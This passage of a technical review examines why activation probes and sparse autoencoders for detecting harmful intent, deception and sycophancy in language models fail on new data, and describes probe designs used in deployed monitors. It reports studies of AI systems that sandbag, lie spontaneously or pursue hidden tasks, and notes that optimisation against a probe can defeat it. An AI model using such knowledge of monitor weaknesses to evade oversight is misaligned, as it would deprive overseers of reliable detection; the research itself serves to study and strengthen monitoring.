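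Personal data is also an easier target than deception, because a phone number looks much the same in any conversation, whereas whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. The two probes used different kinds of non-linear classifier, so the comparison provides little evidence about linear probes. A smaller language model trained for the task matched the SAE probe on one measure and beat it on another. Still, the result shows that SAE features can sometimes transfer better than raw activations. SAEs may also help with safety interventions. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) reports that steering with features from public SAEs defended against jailbreaks better than alternative methods.

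### Linearly encoded is not always linearly readable

Linear probes have mostly outperformed sparse features so far. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers still shouldn't settle for probes. Even if a network stores every concept as a direction, superposition makes the directions overlap, so a linear probe may not be able to read each one.

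Suppose three concepts share a plane, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and at most two are present at once. We want a probe that responds when the first concept is stronger than 0.5. Consider three cases:

| Strengths of the three concepts | Activation | Should the probe respond? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1, 0 | (0.6, 1) | Yes |
| 0.6, 0, 1 | (−0.4, −1) | Yes |
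| 0.1, 0, 0 | (0.1, 0) | No |

The third activation is halfway between the other two, so a linear probe gives it their average score. If both of the others are above the threshold, the third is too. No linear probe can therefore classify all three correctly, even though the activation is a simple weighted sum of the concepts.

A non-linear method can recover the strengths exactly. The three directions divide the plane into three sectors, and every activation lies in one of them or on a border. Since at most two concepts are present, they must be the two whose directions border that sector, and only one pair of strengths produces that activation. This method works only if few concepts are present at once, and SAEs also rely on this assumption.

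The same reasoning applies on a larger scale. With n concepts, of which k are present at once, the number of dimensions d needed for recovery is roughly

non-linear: d ≈ k ln(n/k)

linear: d ≈ (k²/ln k) ln(n/k)

For a million concepts with 100 present, the first formula gives 100 × 9.2, or about 920 dimensions. The second gives (10,000/4.6) × 9.2, or about 20,000. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 dimensions, which is between the two. Both formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are rough. They are also estimates for reading all million concepts. A network with too few dimensions for that could still keep a few important concepts, perhaps including harm, clear enough for a linear probe.

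The difference matters most for combinations of concepts missing from the training data. Suppose that, in the same plane, the first concept appears in training only with the second, giving (1, 1) at full strength, and the negative examples contain the second and third, giving (−1, 0). The difference-of-means direction is (2, 1), with a threshold of 0.5 at the midpoint. When the first concept appears with the third, the activation is (0, −1) and the score is −1, so the probe misses it. The probe has partly learned to detect the second concept, which accompanied the first in training, and to give the third a negative score.

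Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran larger experiments of this kind on artificial data, with between 50 and 10,000 concepts. They compared sparse coding with linear probes and SAEs. Sparse coding runs a new search for each activation to find the few dictionary entries that best reconstruct it, whereas an SAE uses a fixed encoder. When they gave sparse coding the true directions, a classifier trained on its output was about 97% accurate on the held-out combinations, regardless of the number of concepts, so the activations did contain the information and a suitable method could use it.

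With up to 500 concepts, sparse coding still did better than a linear probe (92% against 83%) when it had to learn the dictionary itself. With many more concepts, it learned poor directions and did worse than the probe. SAEs had no consistent advantage over raw activations at any size, and more training data didn't help them catch up.

An SAE could fail because its dictionary is wrong or because its encoder chooses the wrong entries. To find out which, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept the SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the slower search. The results hardly improved, even though the same search had worked well with the true directions, so the main problem was the learned dictionary. Many of its entries pointed in substantially wrong directions.

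It's uncertain how far this applies to real language models. On eight text-classification tasks in Gemma-2-2B, sparse coding averaged 95.8% accuracy, a linear probe 95.6% and an SAE 94.6%. The order is the same as in the artificial experiments, but sparse coding led the linear probe by only 0.2 percentage points. These tasks didn't hold out any combinations of concepts for testing, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that does. For deception, such a benchmark might include lies and medical advice separately in the training data, but lies in medical advice only in the test data.

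### What a failed SAE shows

When no SAE feature matches a safety concept, the concept may be diffuse, the SAE's dictionary may be poor, or the human label may not correspond to anything the network represents. Comparing the SAE with a linear probe on the same unfamiliar data helps distinguish these explanations.

The linear probe for harmful intent reached an AUROC of 0.999 in the DeepMind test, so one direction covered all the jailbreaks tested. This makes the first explanation unlikely, at least for those jailbreaks. But the test did not hold out kinds of harm, so it is weaker evidence about whether one direction would also cover an unseen kind, such as a new type of fraud. The SAE failed partly because its dictionary was poor, since its reconstructions lost relevant information and further training helped.

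Smith and colleagues also suggest that harmful intent may not be one of the network's own concepts. The linear probe could be adding up small contributions from many concepts, which a probe limited to 20 features can't do. In that case, harmful intent would be compact in the sense that one direction recovers it, even though no small set of features does. A commenter on the DeepMind report suggested another possibility, that the network has a concept that matches the benchmark's definition of harm in most cases but not all. An SAE might capture that concept perfectly and still score worse than a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE features predict the model's behavior, such as refusals, instead of whether they match human labels.

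Marks, whose XOR experiments came up earlier, objected that the DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, rather than testing SAEs themselves. He argued that even a perfect dictionary of meaningful features might not produce probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggested that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts. The team also lost confidence in SAEs because of failures at other tasks and known problems such as absorption.

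Both points seem right. The experiment is good evidence against replacing linear probes with current SAEs to detect harmful intent, but weak evidence about how the network represents harmful intent. Marks thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features, for example by removing clearly irrelevant ones. Kantamneni and colleagues did similar pruning, which helped on two of their three tasks.

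Even a perfect dictionary might contain no deception feature if deception lies in how the network's parts work together, as in the earlier Oxford example. The essay on the strong feature hypothesis makes a similar argument using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it knows a rule without storing it anywhere.

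## Why probes fail on new data

A linear probe may fail on new data because the concept is diffuse, because the probe learned something other than the concept from its training examples, because its threshold suits only the old data, or because the model has changed since the probe was trained. These problems need different remedies, and most of them are weak evidence about whether the concept is compact or diffuse.

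### Shortcuts

Researchers often train probes on harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. The collections differ in phrasing and vocabulary, so a probe can separate them without detecting harm. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in seven open chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained classifiers on the last layer's activation at the end of each prompt. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections.

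They then tested the classifiers on other datasets and reported that accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The smaller drops were all on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. On two sets of harmful prompts, accuracy fell by at least 56 points, and one probe for Llama-3.1-70B correctly classified only 0.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

These figures don't measure how well the probes ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. Each test set contained only one kind of prompt, so a poorly placed threshold could account for much of the loss. The Llama probe flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 0.4% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench. Its AUROC on the two sets together could still be as high as 0.95 if nearly all the AdvBench prompts scored just below the threshold and the rest of Dolly scored lower still.

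The controls are better evidence that the probes learned shortcuts. Wang and colleagues trained a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It was 84 to 100% accurate on familiar collections, so those tests hardly required a language model's activations. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove the typical instruction pattern, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly, so they had learned to associate that pattern with harm. They had also learned trigger words, since they flagged 40 to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

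This evidence doesn't show that harmfulness is diffuse. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, 96 to 100% of the answers were correct, so the models could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear probe still might not have been able to read that difference from their activations, because the question may have led the models to work out something they wouldn't otherwise represent. To find out, one could train a probe on harmful and harmless prompts with the same phrasing and test it on other collections.

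Lie detectors have similar problems. Von Klinski and colleagues compared eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception. They treat this mainly as a comparison of training data, because the data determine which unrelated differences a probe can pick up. A forum post, *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, adds that a probe that detects only the instruction to deceive can still pass its tests if researchers also instructed the model to lie in the test data.

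### Choosing the wrong direction

A probe can miss a direction that works on new data even when its training data contain one. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on lies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct told in role-play. They tested the probes on false reports about insider trading and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

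They described the activations using principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added whichever of the first 100 most improved the AUROC on the new task, until the gain fell to 0.001 or less. They used the new task only to choose which components to keep, and the probe's weights still came from role-play. On average, the search kept 8 to 15 components, depending on the task.

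| Probe | AUROC, insider trading reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all dimensions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with labels from the new task | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on the new task, first 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Selection could produce the second row's result by coincidence, so the result doesn't prove that there is a shared deception signal. Suppose role-played lies raise four components by 1 each, while sandbagging raises two of them by 1 and lowers the other two by 1. Sandbagging then doesn't change the score of a probe that weights all four equally. If we keep only the two components that rise in both cases, the probe works, even if their agreement is accidental. With 100 components to choose from, some will probably agree by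 chance. Yoo and Skapars describe the second row's result as an upper bound, because a real monitor wouldn't have labels for the new task.

The third row avoids this problem. For each component, a language model was given the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values, described the difference, and rated how well it should generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components that received the top score in two separate runs. Keeping only these components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for insider trading but only 25% for sandbagging. The components that contributed most to the original probe transferred about as poorly as the whole probe.

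The original probe failed on insider trading mostly because its direction was badly chosen, so this failure is not evidence that deception is diffuse. Sandbagging could still be a separate subtype of deception. Only five components were selected for more than one task, and all the results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and one training set.

### Missed subtypes

If a concept is diffuse, a probe can miss an entire subtype, as in the earlier example of an unseen subtype on its own axis. The average score may barely reveal this. Suppose a probe ranks 95% of lies perfectly and the other 5%, all of one subtype, at chance. Its overall AUROC is

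0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975

If the test set doesn't contain the subtype, the AUROC is 1. We see the false negatives only if we test on each subtype separately.

In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) tested linear probes on instructed and spontaneous deception in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The probes almost always scored an instructed deceptive reply above a truthful reply to the same prompt, but when the deception was spontaneous, they did so at or near chance.

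This contrast may exaggerate the problem, because the spontaneous sample was small and some of its labels are doubtful. In one example, an AI system's prompt stated that a refugee shelter had received only 60% of its promised food, and that management had fired another AI system over a similar shortfall. The reply, labeled deceptive, claimed that 82% of commitments were being met but then disclosed a 40% shortfall. Luikham's probes, also trained on instructed deception, did much better on spontaneous deception. Denials of knowledge are a clearer example of a type of deception that probes miss. Al Zami and colleagues note that, of three probes evaluated in the original benchmark, only the one trained on the benchmark detected them.

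In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) tested how well probes trained on one subtype of a concept work on the others. Checkervarty trained probes for three concepts in Gemma-3-27B: whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could injure someone, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Each concept had four to six subtypes of conversation. For instruction following, these included needless refusals and answers that ignored a newly supplied document. A second test left one subtype out of training and measured how much of the usual improvement on that subtype remained.

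| Concept | AUROC on other kinds, generated data | AUROC on other kinds, existing datasets | Improvement kept without the tested kind, generated | Improvement kept without the tested kind, existing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.98 | 0.87 | 95% | 95% |
| Harmful reply | 0.86 | 0.75 | 90% | 76% |
| Instruction following | 0.80 | 0.59 | about 67% | 51% |

By this measure, high-stakes situations are the most compact of the three concepts and instruction following is the most diffuse. With examples of the right kind, a probe needed only about 7 to 17 of them to make half its eventual improvement, whatever the concept, so the difference doesn't seem to come from some kinds being harder to learn. With a mixture of all the kinds, a probe typically needed 22 examples for the other two concepts but 164 for instruction following, because examples of one kind helped little with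 the others.

Comparing directions would not have revealed this. Checkervarty found that the directions for different kinds were about equally close to perpendicular under all three concepts, although transfer between kinds differed greatly. Leaving each kind out of training in turn is a more direct test. Its result is evidence of a diffuse concept only if shortcuts and poorly chosen directions can't explain it. The test also covers only the kinds that someone thought to list.

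### Topic mistaken for intent

Harmful requests usually concern dangerous subjects, and most ordinary requests don't. A probe can therefore learn to detect the subject instead of the user's intent. The XSTest prompts are designed to prevent this by pairing questions such as how to kill a Python process and how to kill a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on these prompts in four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and tested each probe on a type of prompt left out of its training. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so they had evidently learned to detect more than alarming words.

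The advantage shrank on prompts from OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. There the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At the probes' default threshold, Tsatsos found:

| Kind of prompt | Share flagged, across the four models |
|---|---|
| Toxic requests | 59–81% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29–42% |
| Ordinary instructions | 0–3% |

A test with only toxic and ordinary prompts would have missed most of this problem. Some of the false alarms may be disputable, because the labels came from OR-Bench's own moderation process, but probably too few to explain rates this high.

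One would expect this pattern if harm is a conjunctive concept and the probe gives a dangerous subject too much weight, but that alone doesn't make harm diffuse. A probe might read intent well if its training data made intent the only useful cue. For harmful replies, Checkervarty used three test sets in which the same prompt appeared with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that detected only the topic would score 0.5. Probes trained on generated examples averaged between 0.93 and 0.97 on these sets. In one set the harmless replies were stock refusals, which are easy to distinguish from harmful replies, but the other two sets compared opposite recommendations about the same dilemma. Probes can therefore detect something beyond topic in replies, though intent may be harder to read from a request alone.

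### Thresholds on new datasets

A probe's threshold can fail on new data even if the probe still ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. Suppose harmful prompts score 3, 4 and 5 and harmless ones 0, 1 and 2, with a threshold of 2.5. If every score on a new dataset is lower by 3, the AUROC is still 1 but the probe catches no harmful prompts.

Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19 to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The toxic prompts scored lower than the unsafe XSTest prompts. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately on OR-Bench, so the threshold wasn't the only problem. Overfitting may explain part of the gap. Tsatsos had trained these probes on all 450 XSTest prompts, and a probe with thousands of weights tends to give its training examples more extreme scores than new ones. If Tsatsos used those scores to set the threshold,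 it would have been too high for new prompts from any source.

One can diagnose the problem by comparing the probe's error rates at the old threshold with its AUROC on the new data. If the AUROC is still high, the probe needs a new threshold, and its errors are no reason to conclude that the concept is diffuse. Choosing the new threshold requires suitable data. For deception, *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that one needs scores from models known to be benign, and that these scores may vary with how each model was trained.

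### New versions of a model

Updating a model changes the activations that its probes read. Tsatsos applied each base model's probe, without retraining, to two later versions, a chat model and a model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The difference-of-means direction for safety had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUROC on XSTest changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

A probe measures only the part of the shift that lies along its own direction, and a rotation of 35 degrees leaves most of that part intact. If harm used to move activations along (1, 0) and now moves them equally far along (0.82, 0.57), a probe on the first axis still measures 82% of the movement. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation that new probes achieved. This was more than the angle predicted, probably because part of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's direction.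 A small loss of separation also has little effect on AUROC. If the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, losing a tenth of the separation lowers an AUROC of 0.90 to about 0.88.

The thresholds were less stable. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in the base models and 38 to 68% in the reasoning models. A developer who checked only AUROC after an update would miss this increase in false alarms.

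Duan (2026), however, found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B often made probes perform worse. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in 43 to 54% of tests. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did so in only 1 to 3%. The effect depended heavily on the concept. Across all the updates, 57% of the tests for personal data showed a drop this large, compared with 8% for a probe that distinguished unsafe prompts from similar safe ones.

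Differences between the two studies might explain this. Duan tested every probe at the same six layers, some of which may have been poor choices, while Tsatsos selected layers that worked well on the training data. Some of Duan's updates also trained the model to handle personal data differently, which may have affected what the probes for personal data were measuring.

Duan also found that AUROC understated the drop in practical performance. For harmfulness, the median AUROC fell by only 0.024, but at a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate, the median share of harmful prompts that the probes caught fell by 10 percentage points.

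Retraining the probes on the updated model's activations typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. The information was therefore still in the activations, so these failures aren't evidence that the concept had become diffuse. Duan also repaired probes without labels, by running the same prompts through both versions of the model and fitting a map from the new activations to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where a probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70.

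Another approach replaces raw activations with each input's similarity to a set of reference examples, called anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised AUROC from 0.630 to 0.753 when probes trained on one collection of maths problems were tested on another in the same model. Even when the model changed as well, the anchored probes' AUROC was 0.074 higher than that of ordinary probes tested in the model they were trained on.

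### Text the model did not write

Researchers train many probes on off-policy data, meaning text that the monitored model reads but did not write. The model's own output is called on-policy. Off-policy data are convenient because the same labelled examples work for any model. But a model may represent someone else's lie differently from its own, and its replies may differ in length and style from the probe's training text.

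Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested this on a method that uses a lie detector to decide which replies need careful review during training. The original dataset contained short replies written by people or by more capable models (off-policy replies). The researchers had Llama models produce their own truthful and deceptive replies to the same prompts (on-policy replies), and trained detectors on each kind. The off-policy detector worked well on off-policy replies. But when they applied it to on-policy replies from the 8-billion-parameter model, with a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all the lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful replies.

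In the 70-billion-parameter model, a detector trained on the model's own replies and tested on off-policy replies raised nearly as many false alarms as one trained and tested the other way round. If the only problem were that off-policy text lacks a real decision to lie, on-policy training should help in both cases. A difference in style between training and test text seems a likelier explanation for much of the failure. Training and testing on the same kind of text shows whether a probe can detect the concept at all, and here it could.

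The effect also depends on the behaviour. Checkervarty cites Kirch and colleagues (2026), who studied off-policy data directly and found that the way researchers generate examples matters most for behaviours, such as deception, that depend more on a reply's intent than on its surface form. They also concluded that closing the gap between domains may take much more varied training data.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, provide evidence that training on varied data can work. They assembled 163,016 transcripts with and without false statements, from 28 sources and almost entirely off-policy. They then tested probes on AI agents carrying out computer tasks, some with instructions to pursue a hidden second task as well. The strongest probes identified the steps that served the hidden task with AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks. Detecting the secret instructions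 would not have been enough, because the innocent steps included earlier ones from the same runs, when the agent already had those instructions. The results show that a probe trained off-policy can work on a model's own behaviour, though not that one direction covers all the cases, since the strongest probes were more flexible than linear ones.

A probe can also fail just because a prompt is longer than those it was trained on. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that probes trained on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks did badly on long ones. One cause is averaging the probe's scores over tokens. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful passage score 5 each and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a 40-token prompt but −0.94 in a 2,000-token prompt containing the same passage. This problem doesn't depend on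 how many directions represent harm. Inserting the same request into increasingly long harmless text would expose it.

A further risk is that optimisation against a probe can defeat it, even if the probe works well on ordinary data.

### False alarms when harm is rare

A probe can perform as well in use as it did in testing and still produce mostly false alarms. Many test sets, including all of Checkervarty's, contain equal numbers of positives and negatives, but harmful requests may be very rare in real traffic. The table shows how a probe that catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones would perform on a million requests.

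| Share of requests that are harmful | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 450,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

When 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. This calculation assumes that the probe flags 1% of harmless requests of every kind, but it flags those that sound harmful much more often. If 1% of harmless requests sound harmful and the probe flags 35% of them, these alone produce about 3,500 false alarms per million requests, or 39 for every harmful request caught.

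For half the alarms to be correct at this base rate, the probe would need to keep catching 90% of harmful requests while flagging only 0.009% of harmless ones. A stricter threshold can't achieve both. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the original probe has an AUROC of about 0.995, and a threshold that flags only 0.009% of harmless requests would catch only about 45% of harmful ones, so two thirds of the alarms would still be false.

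Verifying such a low rate also takes a lot of data. If a probe raises no false alarms on *n* randomly chosen harmless requests, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. For 500 requests, the number of ordinary instructions in Tsatsos's test, that limit is 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.009% would require testing the probe on about 33,000 harmless requests from the traffic it will monitor, with no false alarms.

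## Probe designs for diffuse concepts

When a concept's subtypes lie along different directions, the simplest approach is to train one linear probe on all of them. This worked well for known kinds of lie, but the probe may not detect kinds it wasn't trained on. Other options are to use several probes, restrict a probe to better coordinates, give it a nonlinear boundary, change how it combines tokens, or retrain the model to make the concept easier to detect.

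### Several probes joined by "or"

One can train a separate probe for each subtype and raise an alarm if any of them fires. This suits a concept that forms several separate clusters. In the earlier two-axis example, where no single linear probe can flag both types of harmful prompt, this rule classifies all nine prompts correctly:

x₁ − x₂ > 1.5 or x₂ − x₁ > 1.5

Averaging the two scores would not work because they always sum to zero. The unflagged region is what remains after each probe removes part of the space, so it is always convex. The design therefore works best when harmless inputs are similar to one another and harmful ones differ from them in various ways.

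The drawback is that false alarms add up. Suppose each of k probes flags a share a of harmless requests, and their mistakes are independent. A harmless request escapes all of them with probability (1 − a)^k, so the combined false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − a)^k

With 16 probes at 1% each, the combined rate is 14.9%. To keep it at 1%, each probe could flag only 1 − 0.99^(1/16), or about 0.06%.

Probes also catch less at stricter thresholds. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, a specialised probe that catches 90% of its subtype at a 1% false-alarm rate catches only about 65% at 0.06%. A single general probe can use the whole 1% allowance, so it beats the specialised probe on any subtype where it catches more than 65%. Specialised probes are therefore worth adding mainly for subtypes that the general probe mostly misses.

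Real probes share many of their mistakes, so combining them raises the false alarm rate less. If half of each probe's false alarms came from requests that set off all 16, and the rest were independent, the combined rate would be 8.2%. If they shared every false alarm, it would stay at 1%. The deception probes described earlier had highly correlated scores within groups, so their combined rate would probably be well below 14.9%.

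A developer can set the threshold without knowing these correlations. They can put the probes' scores on a common scale, take the highest score for each request in a sample of ordinary traffic, and choose the value that 1% of requests exceed. They can also limit false alarms by requiring several elements to appear together, as GAVEL's rules do.

### Probes in persona coordinates

One can also restrict a probe to a few coordinates in which different subtypes may look alike, instead of adding probes. Yoo and Skapars chose such coordinates from the principal components of their training data. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) derived them from characters that the model plays.

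For deception, they used eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor and a gatekeeper who controls what others learn, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower and an archivist. They also included the default assistant. Llama-3.2-3B answered the same ten questions as each character. Mahadik and Skapars averaged the layer-14 activations over each character's replies, subtracted the mean of all the characters, and computed the principal components of the results. The first three components, u₁, u₂ and u₃, became the new coordinates:

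(z·u₁, z·u₂, z·u₃)

Logistic regression on these coordinates has three weights instead of about 3,000. For sycophancy, the procedure was repeated with five sycophantic characters, such as a flatterer, and five critical ones.

The first component cleanly separated deceptive from honest characters, with the default assistant near the honest ones. The deceptive characters were more spread out than the honest ones, which lay close together. This arrangement would suit several probes joined by "or".

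Mahadik and Skapars then trained probes on each of ten datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, and tested them on the others. For most pairs of datasets about the same behaviour, probes using persona coordinates had a higher AUROC than probes using raw activations, especially where the raw probe had transferred poorly. Some scores fell when the training and test data came from the same dataset, as expected from a method that discards information.

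The sycophancy datasets formed two groups, and probes transferred well within each group but poorly between them. Sycophancy itself may therefore be diffuse, although three of the five datasets come from one benchmark, so the groups may partly reflect where the data came from. The persona coordinates improved transfer between the groups. Coordinates built from both deceptive and sycophantic characters also helped probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

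These results are promising but noisy. The smallest dataset had 84 training and 22 test examples, and at that size the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.13. The main results come from one 3-billion-parameter model, and the check on an 8-billion-parameter model relied on characters played by the smaller model.

The design assumes that the characters cover the ways a model might deceive. A probe can't recover anything the three coordinates leave out. The deceptive characters mostly mislead by omission, so very different lies, such as denials of hazardous knowledge, might be hard to detect in these coordinates.

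### Curved boundaries

A probe can also keep all the dimensions but use a curved boundary. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, added higher powers to a linear probe:

s = w₀ + w·z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ·z)^k

Here k runs from 2 to 5, and each power has 64 learned directions u with weights λ. In the two-axis example, one quadratic term is enough, because (x₁ − x₂)² is 9 for every harmful prompt of either type and 0 for every harmless one.

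For Gemma-3-27B, a quadratic term with a separate weight for every ordered pair of the 5,376 dimensions would need about 29 million weights. The version with 64 directions per power has about 1.4 million weights in total, compared with 5,377 for a linear probe. Oldfield and colleagues trained the linear part first, froze it, and then added one power at a time, so a monitor can stop after the linear part if the score is already clear. In Gemma, stopping once the score was clear often performed as well as the full polynomial, while using only slightly more weights per prompt, on average, than the linear probe.

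All the probes use the average activation over a prompt's tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of the boundary's shape. The table shows F1 scores on the test set of WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of its flags that are correct.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial |
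|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. In Qwen, its advantage had been 1.85 points on validation data from the same collection as the training data, so most of that gain didn't carry over to the test set.

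For some subtypes, the difference between the probes was larger than these averages. In one layer of Gemma, the polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving social stereotypes. Some subtypes of harm may therefore need a curved boundary even if most don't. But Oldfield and colleagues included these subtypes in training, so the result doesn't show that a curved boundary helps with unseen ones.

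The same Gemma probes were also tested on other datasets, including ToxicChat. There, the polynomial probe caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and flagged 8.0% of harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and flagged 12.5%. The polynomial probe was better on both measures, so a difference in thresholds can't explain the result. Some of the remaining false alarms reflect different standards of harm. For example, a request for bikini wallpapers is labeled harmless in ToxicChat, but the probes flagged it.

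### Pooling over tokens

A monitor has to combine the scores of many tokens into one. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt, as the earlier example with 20 harmful tokens showed. An attention probe instead learns which tokens should count:

f = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), where aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j, which may first pass through a small neural network. The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines the token's score. Most attention probes add up several such terms with different q and v. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) used Llama-3.3-70B and introduced another probe, which averages the scores within every short window of tokens and keeps the highest average.

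A probe that uses the highest score flags a prompt if any one token or window exceeds the threshold, so the false-alarm formula applies here too. If each token of a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of setting off the probe, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of setting it off. Neighbouring tokens have correlated scores, so the real figure would be lower, but longer prompts would still produce more false alarms.

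Kramár and colleagues compared these methods on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They made the long prompts by inserting short requests into code that was usually close to a million tokens long. The table shows error rates in per cent.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Harmless security conversations flagged |
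|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 70.5 | 8.2 |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.0 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Attention within ten-token windows | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1 | 0.7 | 8.7 | 19.7 |

For long prompts, pooling mattered much more than the shape of the boundary. A linear probe missed nearly all the long attacks when it used the overall average, but under 2% when it used the highest moving average. The ordinary attention probe included a small neural network, so it could draw curved boundaries, but it still missed 88% of these attacks.

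But the linear probe with a moving average had far too many false alarms. Attention within windows avoided most of them, either because it learned which tokens to weight or because its scores were non-linear. The experiment can't separate these explanations, since it didn't include a linear probe with the same windows and learned weights.

The linear probes were also at a disadvantage because Kramár and colleagues had tuned the training settings for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with about 0.95 for logistic regression and 0.98 for an attention probe. A well-trained linear probe would have come considerably closer to the attention probe on those tasks, and might have done so for cyberattacks too.

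Training on long prompts worked about as well as using windows but took 22 times as much compute. An automated search that started from an attention probe and tried about 2,500 designs also arrived at probes that take the highest score over tokens.

### Probes in deployed systems

Work by Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google uses in public versions of Gemini. They compared classifiers by a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The probe with attention windows had an error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, but cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. When the probe handled the clear cases and passed about 8% of requests to Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone. However, the error bars were wide, and the researchers chose this operating point using the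 test data.

Anthropic's system also begins with a probe, and this one is linear. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe its use against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads every layer at once and computes a score zₜ at each token t as the conversation proceeds. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens to get a smoothed score z̄ₜ, then gave the error at each token a weight proportional to

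exp(z̄ₜ)

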